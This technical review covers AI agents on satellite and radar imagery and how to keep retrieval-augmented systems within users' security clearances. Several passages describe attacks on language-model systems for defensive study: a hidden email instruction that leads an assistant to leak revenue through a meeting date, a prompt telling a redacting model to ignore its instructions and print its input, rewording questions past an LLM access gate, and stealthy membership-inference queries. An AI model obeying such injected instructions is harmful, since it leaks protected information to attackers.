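|---|---|---|---|
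| ThinkGeo | 436 | 26.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23.9% |
| Earth-Bench | 248 | 70.2% | GPT-5, 68.1% |
| TerraLogic | 545 | 33.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32.1% |
| TerraBench | 403 | 21.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% |

On ThinkGeo, the original agent with GPT-4o scored 9.8%, so there has been clear progress. Models newer than these may do better still. The high figure for Earth-Bench warrants some caution because the worked examples offer answer options, and a model can pick the right one even if its calculation is wrong.

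The answer options can also penalise caution. One question asks for the average land temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the data contain no images from September. The agent detected the gap before it called any tool. The scoring rules required it to choose an option, so it chose the one closest to the June to August average, and that option was wrong. The useful answer for an intelligence analyst would have been the three-month average with a note that September was missing.

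*TerraBench* scores tool use and numerical accuracy separately. Many of the benchmark's tasks take 50 to 60 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59 out of 100 for tool use but got only 23% of the values within tolerance, so a test that checked just whether it called sensible tools would have greatly overstated its reliability. Across the models whose failures Nguyen and colleagues analysed, 70% to 97% of failed tasks involved passing a wrong value to a tool, such as a wrong date or area.

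### How a tool's mistake reaches the answer

Programs that detect objects or measure areas can finish without an error message and still be wrong. To see how often this mattered, Liu and colleagues examined 1,229 runs of the three benchmarks' original agents, which ran on GPT-5 for Earth-Bench and GPT-4o for the other two. In 88% to 92% of tasks, the agent relied on at least one result from a detection or measurement program. The other columns show the outcomes of those tasks.

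| Benchmark | Tasks with a wrong tool result | Share of these where the error reached the answer | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | 22.7% | 82.0% | about 17% |
| ThinkGeo | 41.3% | 91.5% | about 35% |
| TerraLogic | 39.8% | 93.2% | about 33% |

The last column is the product of the rates. On ThinkGeo, more than a third of all tasks ended in a wrong answer that matched a tool's mistake. Checking these answers against the tool's output would not have caught the errors.

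To fix this, the team makes each tool return evidence of how it got its result, such as the outlines it drew, its confidence scores and the number of usable pixels. A program first checks that nothing is missing. Then a second copy of the language model, which isn't given the agent's reasoning, compares the result with the image and accepts it, rejects it or requests more evidence.

With GPT-5, checking results lowered the share of tool errors that reached the answer from 93–97% to 70–76%. The figures with and without checking cover different sets of tasks, because checking changes what the agent does next. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points on the main scores. The agent answered correctly in 47% of the 520 tasks in which the checker accepted a result after asking for more evidence. One likely reason the checker doesn't help more is that it is the same model as the agent.

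### Combining uncertain steps

An answer often depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose a detector identifies a ship correctly 90% of the time, and a tracking program links a series of radar positions to the right ship 90% of the time. The claim that the *Orsa* sailed from the outer anchorage to berth 4 depends on both steps being correct. If their errors are independent, both are correct 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so a stated confidence of 90% in the claim is too high.

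Errors are often correlated, because haze, a crowded harbour or a mistake in a shared ship register can mislead both programs at once. If each step is right with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then:

$$P(\text{both right}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \qquad P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, both steps are right 85.5% of the time, instead of the 81% expected if they were independent. Correlation helps a little when a claim needs both steps, but it does harm when an analyst uses one source to confirm another. Wednesday's satellite image and radar image both show the *Orsa*. If each identification is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when the errors are independent and 5.5% of the time when $\rho = 0.5$.

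Averages can also hide the cases in which the answer is least reliable. In this invented example, both programs are right 90% of the time overall but do much worse in haze, and within each kind of weather their errors are independent:

| Weather | Share of records | Detector right | Track linked correctly | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Hazy | 20% | 58% | 58% | 34% |
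| All | 100% | 90% | 90% | 84% |

An answer about a hazy day should carry the 34%, not the 81% or the 84%.

A program that is right about 90% of images can still be wrong in most of its reports of a particular ship, if that ship rarely appears. Suppose one in 100 images of cargo ships shows the *Orsa*, and the program is right about 90% of the images that show the ship and 90% of those that don't. In 100 images, it will make about ten false reports and at most one true one, so only about one report in twelve is true. To attach a useful probability to a sighting, a system needs the error rate for that kind of report in similar conditions. It also needs a list of the programs and data that supposedly separate sightings share.

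*RSure-Agent* includes a table of how well each tool has done on each type of task. The object-detection tool scores 0.93 on counting tasks, while the change-detection tool scores 0.32 on change-detection tasks. These scores are only a rough guide, because a tool gets credit when the agent's final answer is right, even if the tool contributed little.

### From open images to classified sensors

The testing methods also work for a classified archive, but the scores are a much less reliable guide to performance there. ThinkGeo's 436 tasks use only optical images, so they don't test radar images like the one from Wednesday night. The images range in resolution from about 1.5 centimetres to 3.5 metres per pixel, and a detector that works well at one resolution often does worse at another. A sharper sensor should reduce errors caused by unclear details, but it won't reduce those caused by searching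 the wrong part of a large scene.

The tools may not work as well on other data either. *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) describes Earth-Bench's ready-made tools as closely tailored to that benchmark's own data. ThinkGeo takes its images from public datasets, which some models may have seen in training. Tailored tools and previously seen images would both make the published scores overestimate performance on an unfamiliar archive. But an agency can train detectors on data from its own sensors and targets, and these may do better than the benchmarks' general tools at finding ordinary ships in plain view.

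Concealment is harder to allow for. The benchmarks use objects such as swimming pools, storage tanks and parked cars, and none appears to include targets whose owners try to fool the sensor. A ship's crew can cover a deck, switch off a transmitter or put a decoy at the berth, all without tampering with the stored images. Errors then concentrate on the targets an analyst most wants to find. A good decoy can also mislead a camera and a radar together, so their errors are correlated and a second sighting adds little.

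An average error rate from open images can't be adjusted for concealment, because it doesn't measure how often concealment succeeds. An agency could measure that by hiding some of its own ships and vehicles, recording them with the real sensors and then asking the system where they were, though the test would cover only the concealment methods its own side had thought of.

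## How can each user be kept to the records they are cleared to see?

A language model can repeat anything in its prompt, so the safest way to keep a secret record out of an answer is to keep it out of the prompt. Software therefore has to check each record against the user's clearance before adding it to the prompt. The rules for this check are decades old, but it is harder to apply them to everything the system makes from the records, such as embeddings, summaries, stored answers and fine-tuned models.

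### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE wrote a mathematical model of secrecy for the US Air Force. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, users can't read a record whose label is above their own ("no read up"), and a program working at one label can't write to a file or screen with a lower one ("no write down").

"Above" needs a definition, because a label has a level $\ell$ and a set of compartments $C$. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

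$$(\ell_1, C_1) \succeq (\ell_2, C_2) \quad\text{if}\quad \ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ \text{ and }\ C_1 \supseteq C_2$$

A user may read a record if the user's label dominates the record's, meaning that the user's clearance is at least as high as the record's classification and the user has access to all of the record's compartments. Suppose the harbour archive put Thursday's drone video in one compartment and Friday's signals report in another. A user with a Top Secret clearance and access to only the signals compartment could read the report but not watch the video, even though the video is classified Secret.

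The ban on writing down prevents leaks by people who have the right clearance. A Top Secret user's program might copy Friday's report into an open file, by mistake or because someone has tampered with the program. A language model that reads the report and then posts an answer in an open chat does the same. Sending a question to an open network can also count as writing down. If an analyst asks a search service there whether the *Orsa* sailed after Friday's call, the question reveals that someone intercepted a call. Agencies can avoid this by copying open records onto the Top Secret network and searching them there.

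Applied strictly, the ban would stop anyone with a Top Secret clearance from writing an unclassified e-mail. In practice, users can log in at a lower label, and authorised officials can lower a record's label after a review.

### Roles, attributes and need to know

Levels and compartments don't establish whether a user has a need to know. In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles such as "harbour analyst", and users get the permissions of their roles. Attribute-based access control applies a rule to facts about the user, the record and the circumstances. A rule might require that the user works on the port the record covers and that the request comes from the Secret network. *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues) describes roles as simple but inflexible, and attributes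 as flexible but complex to set up and manage.

Both methods can work alongside clearance levels. In the NATO-style design by Özgür and Uygun, users can see a document only if both their clearance and their roles permit it. The design has no compartments, so an agency would have to represent them as roles.

The system needs these attributes before a search starts. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company security system in which AI works out in advance how staff, projects and data relate, because there isn't time to do so when a request arrives. This makes decisions fast, but they can rely on outdated facts. If an analyst left the harbour team this morning and the personnel database still lists her there, the system will still let her see the team's records.

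### The label of an answer

Suppose a system makes an answer, a summary or an embedding from records with labels $(\ell_1, C_1), \dots, (\ell_n, C_n)$. Anyone who reads the output might learn something about any of those records. Under the ban on reading up, the reader's label must therefore dominate all of theirs. The lowest label that ensures this has the highest of the levels and all of the compartments:

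$$(\ell_{\text{out}}, C_{\text{out}}) \succeq \left(\max_i \ell_i,\ \bigcup_i C_i\right)$$

An output's label must be at least as restrictive as the label of every record used to produce it. Otherwise, someone could read the output without being allowed to read one of those records. The label may need to be more restrictive than this minimum, because facts can be more sensitive together than apart.

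The rule has to cover every record in the prompt, since nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced the wording. If Thursday's Secret video was in the prompt, an answer that mentions only Monday is also labelled Secret. Over time, answers get higher labels than they need, which hides harmless ones from people who could use them. To get an open answer, the system can run the question again with only open records.

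Embeddings need labels too. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, finds that embeddings leak information, despite a common belief that they hide it. The embedding of Friday's report is therefore Top Secret, and so is any index that contains it.

### Where the check can sit

| Place of the check | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | The system searches only indexes the user may read | Many indexes to maintain |
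| Pre-filtering | Software removes forbidden records, then searches the rest | Slow searches for users who may see much of a large archive |
| Post-filtering | Software searches everything, then removes forbidden results | Too few results, or wider searches to replace them |
| Row-level rules | The database hides forbidden rows from every query | Careful management of accounts |
| A model that decides | A language model judges the question, the records or the answer | Wrong decisions and extra model calls |

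Separate indexes give the strongest protection, because a faulty query can't reach an index on another network. The harbour archive would need three indexes, one for the six open records, one for the three Secret records and one for the Top Secret record. A user with a Secret clearance would search the open and Secret indexes and merge the results.

Compartments make this much harder, because four levels (including open) and ten compartments give $4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096$ possible labels. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes a system that instead groups records into indexes by the combinations of roles that are allowed to see them. An agency with a separate network for each level would probably keep one index per network and use filters for the compartments.

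### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose a user without a clearance asks on which days the *Orsa* was at berth 4. The system returns the five closest records, and the five records that show the ship there rank highest.

| | Post-filtering | Pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | All ten | The six open ones |
| Five closest | 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 4, 3, 2, 7 |
| Records returned | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2, 7 |

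Both methods find the images from Monday and Wednesday. Pre-filtering also returns Tuesday's clouded image, so the model can report that Tuesday is unknown. The other two records, of the container terminal and the tugs, are irrelevant but harmless.

If post-filtering returns only two records, a user who knows that a search normally returns five can work out that the system withheld three close matches. This is one of several ways permitted output can reveal a secret.

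Some databases search more widely to replace the withheld records. According to *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), the vector database Milvus doubles the size of the search until enough permitted results remain. In the harbour example, a search for five records leaves only two that the user may see, so the database searches for ten, which leaves six, and returns five of them. This hides how many records the system withheld, but repeating the search takes time, and the delay can hint that some were withheld.

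If a user may see a share $s$ of the archive, and permission is unrelated to similarity, a search must return about $k/s$ records for $k$ to remain after filtering. A user who may see 1% of the archive would need about 1,000 results to get ten. In the harbour example, though, the user may see 60% of the records but only 40% of the top five, because the secret sensors were watching the ship. Real archives probably show the same pattern, so post-filtering would remove most results on the most sensitive subjects.

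*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that post-filtering is often fast but may find fewer relevant records. It names pgvector, a PostgreSQL database extension, as a common example. An agency that adds such an extension to an existing database could get post-filtering without choosing it.

The simplest kind of pre-filtering compares the question with every record the user may see. If the archive has $N$ records, each embedding has $d$ entries, and the user may see a fraction $s$ of the records, this takes about $Nsd$ multiplications. With a million records and 1,000 entries, that is 5 million multiplications for a user who may see 0.5% of the archive and 600 million for one who may see 60%. *RACORN* (2026) reports that pre-filtering outperforms the other methods when the user may see less than roughly 0.5% of the records, provided the list of permitted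 records is already available.

When a user is cleared to see a larger share of the records, a graph index can be faster. It links each embedding to its neighbours, so a search can follow the links towards the closest matches without comparing the question with every record. Some methods check permissions during the search. ACORN, for example, follows only links to permitted records.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, divided 3,600 documents from a medical question-and-answer collection equally among nine access policies and searched them without a filter. Every query returned at least one forbidden document, and 86% of all returned passages were forbidden. Random selection would give 89%, so similarity search alone did almost nothing to keep forbidden passages out. An ideal pre-filter raised recall in the first ten results from 28% to 44%, because forbidden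 documents no longer took up places in those results. Pre-filtering is therefore the better default for a classified archive, even where it is slower.

A tester can check a filter by asking questions it should refuse. The test in *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents, and counts how many return at least one forbidden passage. Even if none of 300 independent questions leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%.

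### Rules inside the database

When a language model writes database queries, an instruction to respect the user's clearance isn't enough, because the model can ignore it. Row-level security puts the rule in the database itself. In PostgreSQL, with levels numbered from 0 for open to 3 for Top Secret, it could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE detections ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY no_reading_up ON detections FOR SELECT
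USING (
  level <= (SELECT c.level FROM clearances c
            WHERE c.username = current_user)
  AND compartments <@ (SELECT c.compartments FROM clearances c
                       WHERE c.username = current_user)
);
```

The symbol `<@` means "is contained in". The database applies this condition to every query on the table, whatever the model wrote. The harbour query from earlier would return Monday and Wednesday for a user without a clearance, and would also return Thursday for a user with a Secret clearance.

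The rule works only if each user has their own database account, because `current_user` is the same for everyone who shares one. Some systems instead store the user's clearance in a session setting, but then the software must stop the model's query from changing it. Administrators and the table's owner bypass such rules by default.

Hidden rows also make questions with "not" more dangerous. If a user without a clearance asks which days the *Orsa* was not at berth 4, the result wrongly includes Thursday, because the database hides the row for the drone video. The answer should state only that no record available to the user shows the ship that day.

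### A model as the gate

If a language model controls access, an administrator can describe roles in ordinary words and change them quickly. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may use only certain spells. One model checks the question against the role descriptions and writes an answer. A smaller model then checks that the retrieved text supports the answer, and the first model checks the answer against the user's role.

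The test had 389 questions, 261 of which ARBITER should have blocked. With the best of four open models, it was right on 85% of the questions. It blocked 91% of the forbidden questions and allowed about 24. It also wrongly blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones.

A conventional filter that matched roles with tags was right on 91% of the questions and let about five forbidden ones through. The model could answer those from memory because the spells are public. A general model is unlikely to have seen secret records in training, so the conventional filter should leak less on a classified archive.

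An access check that lets through one in eleven forbidden questions is too weak, because users can reword a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would probably succeed. Lorenzo and colleagues warn that the approach may not suit classified document systems. They tested fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But once a record has a label, an ordinary program can compare that label with a user's clearance and get the same result every time.

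A model may be more useful for finding missing labels. Yesil and colleagues added markings such as "confidential" to 167 public research posters and had models read them. Access decisions were 92% accurate using text, 78% using images and 93% using both. Even the best result leaves about 12 wrong decisions, so a person should confirm each suggested label before a filter uses it.

### Separation by geometry

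Another method, meant for databases on hosts that the agency doesn't fully trust, builds the access rules into the embeddings. A trusted server transforms the embeddings under each access policy with a secret key and sends only the transformed embeddings to the database. It transforms each question in the same way, so the question is close to records under its own policy and far from all others.

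One version rotates each embedding and then adds extra entries, called an anchor. All records under a policy share the same anchor, and different policies' anchors are at right angles to each other. If the original embeddings have length 1 and the anchors have length $M$, the similarities between a question and a record have these limits:

$$\text{same policy} \ge \frac{M^2 - 1}{M^2 + 1} \qquad \text{different policy} \le \frac{1}{M^2 + 1}$$

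When $M^2$ is greater than 2, every record under the question's policy ranks above every record under another policy. For example, with $M^2 = 3$, the similarity is at least 0.5 within a policy and at most 0.25 across policies.

In tests by Nouyep and colleagues, searches returned no forbidden documents, and recall matched that of the ideal pre-filter. But keeping users' search results apart doesn't keep the database's contents secret. The researchers gave an attacker pairs of original and transformed embeddings and counted how many the attacker needed to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top ten results. The ranges cover three embedding models.

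| Method | Pairs needed to recover original embeddings | Pairs needed to forge a question |
|---|---|---|
| Secret rotation with added noise | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| Shared rotation with an anchor | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Encryption that preserves distances | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

This attack makes demanding assumptions, because the attacker must be a user who gets pairs from the target policy with the host's help and can send forged questions straight to the database. The shared rotation is easier to attack, because users can learn it from pairs under their own policy and then need only one pair from the target policy.

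The database host could also attack without pairs or keys, by grouping the stored embeddings by similarity to recover almost perfectly which records belonged to the same policy. On a classified system, this could reveal how many records each compartment holds. The same method recovered essentially nothing about the policies from untransformed embeddings.

The method is also easy to misconfigure. When the researchers used an anchor setting designed for another distance measure, recall fell to 2%. The system still returned no forbidden documents, so testing only for leaks would not have revealed the problem.

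Geometric separation can supplement a pre-filter but shouldn't replace one. The transformed embeddings should keep the labels of the records they came from. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that a trusted server authenticate every question before it reaches the database, and that administrators change the keys regularly.

### Several people in one conversation

If two analysts share a chat, both will read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that a system should use only content that everyone involved may see. In Bell-LaPadula terms, a group of $m$ people has the lowest of their levels and only the compartments they all share:

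$$(\ell_{\text{group}}, C_{\text{group}}) = \left(\min_j \ell_j,\ \bigcap_j C_j\right)$$

If a Top Secret analyst and a Secret analyst ask about the *Orsa* in the same conversation, the system can use only the nine records both are cleared to see, so its answer can include only three days. The Top Secret analyst would have to ask alone to learn about Friday. Someone who joins the conversation later can read the earlier messages, so the system needs to check that they are cleared to see those messages before it lets them in.

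The Microsoft researchers use an e-mail example to explain why checking only the asker's permissions isn't enough. Bob sends Alice a message with a hidden instruction telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest a meeting on that day of the month. The assistant finds a revenue of $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice sees a harmless date and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob. A filter that scans the text for secrets would probably miss the leak too. If the system had also checked Bob's permissions, the revenue would never have entered the prompt.

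Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice approve the use of content that Bob can't see. That makes sense for her own company documents, but an analyst usually has no authority to release a Secret record to someone without a clearance. A classified system should therefore leave the record out.

### Searches that follow links

Some archives store records in a graph that links them to people, ships and companies. Suppose Friday's report names the company that operates the tugs in Thursday's open tracking data. A search could go from the *Orsa* to the report, then to the company, then to the tugs. A check on the final result would pass because the tracking data are open, but a user without a clearance would learn that something connects the *Orsa* with those tugs.

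Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every step through the graph. In this example, the search would stop at Friday's report. The links need labels too, because a link between two open records can come from a secret source. Xu and colleagues add that access and privacy controls for RAG commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

### Caches and conversation memory

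Many systems save time by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. If a Top Secret user has already asked about the *Orsa*, a cache that doesn't check clearances would give the four-day answer to the next user who asks a similar question, even if that user isn't cleared to see it.

Checking the stored answer's label would prevent that leak but could still give a user an incomplete answer. A Top Secret user is allowed to read the open two-day answer, but would then miss Thursday and Friday. A safer cache reuses an answer only for users with exactly the same access rights as the person who first asked. Fewer answers can then be reused, so responses are slower and computing costs are higher.

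The same access rules apply to notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. A summary of a chat about Friday's report is Top Secret, so the assistant must not load it when the same analyst later works in an open session. An agent that passes data between tools also has to keep the classification labels attached to it at each step.

### Wrong and changing labels

A filter can only enforce the labels it has. If someone wrongly marks Thursday's video as open, even a perfect filter will show it to everyone. Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing access lists to future work.

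When an official raises a record's label, the system must also update the record's description and embedding, along with any stored answers and summaries made from it. To do this, the system needs a list of the source records for each of these items. Raised labels should take effect immediately because any delay can cause a leak, whereas a delay in lowering a label only withholds information for longer.

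Some fast indexes make this difficult because they build the labels into their structure. *RACORN* points out that access rights can change while an index is in use, but that one such index, VecFlow, can't be changed after it is built. Another, Filtered-DiskANN, lets an agency add new records but make no other changes. An agency could instead keep the labels in a separate table that the search checks each time, though this would make searches somewhat slower.

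### Records with mixed labels

If a report has one Top Secret paragraph among several unclassified ones, labeling the whole report Top Secret hides the unclassified paragraphs from users without a clearance. US rules require authors to mark which portions of a document are classified, so software can split the report along those markings and label each part separately. A passage that spans two portions takes the higher of their labels.

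Older text may have no such markings. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested a system in which a language model removes sensitive details from the text before it is put in a prompt with the user's question. The model follows rules in ordinary language, such as "hide the names of doctors". The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys. The completeness score measures how much of the harmless information it keeps. The attack is a question that tells the model to ignore its instructions and print all the text it received.

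| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rules in the answering prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrase the text first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replace sensitive words first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Removing restricted details first works much better than telling the answering model not to reveal them, but even the best method still broke more than a fifth of the rules when attacked. That method was also the slowest, and both new methods need at least two model calls per question instead of one.

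The first version of the paper claimed "strong resilience to prompt injection attacks". A later version by Al Masoud and colleagues claims a promising improvement against an outside attacker who asks a single question. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the researchers used one simple attack template, small models and short artificial articles. They also scored privacy by searching for telltale words, so a response that revealed a secret in different words could count as safe.

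This kind of redaction might help people prepare documents for release, but it isn't reliable enough to let uncleared users ask questions about Top Secret text.

### Models trained on classified data

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on an organisation's own data. The model can then repeat or paraphrase that data, even when no search takes place. The label rule for answers also applies to a fine-tuned model, which has at least the combined label of all the records it learned from. Bhatt and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and would give such a model only to people who are allowed to read every training document.

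An agency therefore has to choose between more training data and more users. Suppose the harbour archive serves 100 people, of whom 60 have no clearance, 30 have a Secret clearance and 10 have a Top Secret clearance:

| Training records | People who may use the model | Records × people |
|---|---|---|
| 6 open | 100 | 600 |
| 9 up to Secret | 40 | 360 |
| All 10 | 10 | 100 |

With three levels, there are only three sensible options. Compartments and individual access lists create many more, and it is computationally hard to find the one with the highest score, meaning the number of records multiplied by the number of people. Bhatt and colleagues use a faster approximation, and Microsoft offers a first version of it in Copilot Tuning. The highest-scoring option isn't always the best choice. In the harbour, it is the model trained without any secret records, which may be useless for the task.

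Özgür and Uygun propose training a separate expert model for each combination of role and level, and using only those that the user may access. Four roles and five levels, including unclassified, would require 20 experts. The agency would also need to keep restricted data out of any component that all users share, including the program that chooses among the experts.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits each record's influence on the model, reduces leaks but doesn't remove the need for these restrictions. Bhatt and colleagues note that it still allows some leakage and normally protects only individual records. A secret programme might appear in hundreds of related reports, and protecting them all as a group would make the model much less useful.

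RAG is easier to maintain than a model trained on the records, because an administrator can change a record's label without retraining. If an official raises the label of a record that a model was trained on, the agency has to retrain the model without that record or withdraw the model from everyone who may no longer read it.

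## What can leak when no forbidden record is shown?

Even if a filter keeps every forbidden record out of the prompt, people can sometimes work out a secret from totals, details in permitted answers or the embeddings in the index. Sensor archives are especially vulnerable because an otherwise harmless picture can reveal a secret about the sensor that took it.

*AARO and the Declassification Process*, from the Pentagon office that investigates reports of unidentified objects (AARO, 2025), gives the example of an F-35 pilot who photographs a soda can with the jet's camera. The image could be classified because its resolution and metadata might show what the camera can and can't do. An adversary who combined this with other facts about the aircraft might learn how to avoid detection. For the same reason, images of birds and balloons may stay classified even after the office has identified the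 objects.

Describing an image in text instead of showing it can still reveal what the sensor can do. An answer that mentions a 40-centimetre gap between two containers on a rainy night reveals little about the containers, but it shows that some sensor can see a gap that small in the dark and through rain.

### Harmless answers that add up

Aggregation means that separate pieces of information reveal more together than any of them does alone. Suppose officials clear 50 answers for release, each giving the size of an object in a radar image and the time of the image. No single answer reveals how small an object the radar can detect, but the smallest size among the 50 gives a good idea. The times also show when the radar tends to pass. A program that labels each answer separately won't detect this.

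In an inference attack, someone deliberately asks permitted questions to work out a protected fact. Suppose the harbour archive lets a user without a clearance ask for totals over all levels, because a total doesn't show any record. The user asks how many records place the *Orsa* at berth 4 in two different periods:

| Period | Total over all levels | Records the user can see | Hidden records |
|---|---|---|---|
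| Monday to Friday | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Monday to Thursday | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The difference shows that one hidden record dates from Friday. There is no open image of the berth that day, so the user knows a secret sensor was watching or listening. If the ship's crew saw no aircraft but remember a radio call, they may guess that someone intercepted it.

Refusing to give small totals wouldn't prevent this. With a minimum of three, the system would refuse a question about Friday alone but still answer both questions in the table.

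The label rule for answers makes the five-day total Top Secret because the system needs Friday's report to compute it. An agency that enforces the rule strictly doesn't have this problem, but it might make an exception for a count because it looks harmless. Keyword search can accidentally reveal similar information. If the software counts words over the whole archive and displays its BM25 scores, a change in the weight of "Orsa" can reveal that a hidden report mentions her.

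### Adding noise to totals

Differential privacy can limit any one record's influence on a total, just as it can for a trained model. Take two archives, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A randomised program $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two archives swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit, and the strictest version sets it to 0. The guarantee holds even against someone who already knows every other record.

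For a count, one record changes the true answer by at most 1. The system can meet the definition with $\delta = 0$ by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, which has this density:

$$p(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

Suppose the user asks how many records show the *Orsa* on Friday, and the system adds noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ and rounds the result. The table compares the real archive, where the count is 1, with one that lacks Friday's report.

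| Published answer | If the true count is 1 | If the true count is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 39% | 19% |
| 2 or more | 30% | 11% |

Any given answer is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely with one archive as with the other. If both cases are equally likely, a user who takes any positive answer as a sign of a hidden record will be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The noise hides the record only partly, but it already makes the count nearly useless.

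Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the user asks 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average will almost always reveal whether the true count is 0 or 1. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ together guarantee only $\varepsilon = 100$. The system could save its answer and repeat it, but the user could then ask about overlapping periods.

A better method is to set a total budget for $\varepsilon$ and stop answering when it runs out. If a budget of 1 is split equally among ten questions, each gets $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the average error is ten records. That is twice the *Orsa*'s total of five, but it would hardly matter in a count of 5,000 ships passing through a strait. Noise therefore suits statistics about large numbers of records, not questions about one ship in one week.

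A guarantee for each record also gives weaker protection to a secret that several records share. Three hidden records show the *Orsa*, and the real secret may be that anyone was watching her at all. If the system protects each record at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for all three together is only $\varepsilon = 3$, which allows some answers to be about 20 times as likely with the records as without them. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such guarantees in RAG, gives the example of a patient with 20 records. If the system protects each record at $\varepsilon = 10$, the general guarantee for the patient is only $\varepsilon = 200$.

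Even $\varepsilon = 10$ for a single record is a weak guarantee. With $\delta = 0$, the definition would allow an attacker to tell with 99.995% accuracy whether the record is there, although actual attacks may be much less accurate. Reported values for several of the systems in the survey are around 5 or 10.

### Adding noise to written answers

A written answer is harder to protect than a count. Some systems split the fetched records into groups, run the language model once for each group, and choose the next word by a vote across the runs, with noise added. According to Zhang's survey, one such system mostly does better than a model without an archive only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 10 per answer. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method in which the system drafts an answer from each record, uses noise in selecting the most frequent keywords,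 and writes the final answer from those keywords. According to the survey, this method starts to help at about $\varepsilon = 2$.

These methods keep information that many records share and drop information found in only one. For the *Orsa*, this removes what the analyst needs, because Friday appears in only one report. An answer that reliably included Friday when that report was in the archive, and omitted it otherwise, would break the guarantee.

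*Private-RAG* (2025) describes a system that answers many questions and gives each record its own budget. According to *ScoreShield* (2026), tests of such systems have covered, for instance, 100 questions under a total $\varepsilon$ of 10. The system sets no fixed limit on the number of questions, but it stops using a record when that record's budget runs out. If many analysts asked about the *Orsa*, Thursday's video might drop out of the search, and later users cleared to see it would get an incomplete answer.

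Another option is to generate an artificial archive once, with noise, and answer every question from it. Users can then ask any number of questions without weakening the guarantee. But they can't retrieve anything the artificial archive leaves out, and an invented record about the *Orsa* isn't evidence that the ship was at the berth.

Differential privacy also conflicts with showing sources. A system can display a real record only if the record is in the archive, and differential privacy limits the probability of displaying it to $\delta$. Four of the five systems in the survey set $\delta$ at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the fifth sets it to 0, but a citation would display the record every time. Analysts need citations to check answers, but an agency that gives them original records as evidence can't claim this protection for those records.

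### Finding out whether the archive holds a record

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record is in an archive, which can itself be a secret. If the *Orsa*'s owner learned that the archive held a report on Friday's call, they would know that someone had intercepted the call and could switch to another channel.

The attacker usually needs a copy of the record or a good idea of what it says. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, consider this impractical for private archives, because outsiders rarely have the documents. But people under surveillance know what they said and where they were, which is much of what the records contain.

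An early version of the attack, in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), asked the model yes-or-no questions about the text it had received. Later attacks are harder to notice. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) uses ordinary questions that the system can answer only if it has the record. The attack took 30 questions and cost less than $0.02 per record. Simple detectors flagged prompts from older attacks up to 76 times as often as these questions.

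*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) cuts the number of questions an attack needs to about five. The attack software compares each answer with the target record, much as a faithfulness checker does. A system whose answers closely follow its records should therefore be easier to attack than one whose answers often don't.

These attacks work only if the system fetches the record for the attacker. With a correct pre-filter, a user without a clearance gets the same answers whether or not Friday's report is in the archive. Information from the report can still get past the filter through a wrong label, a stored answer or a shared model trained on the report.

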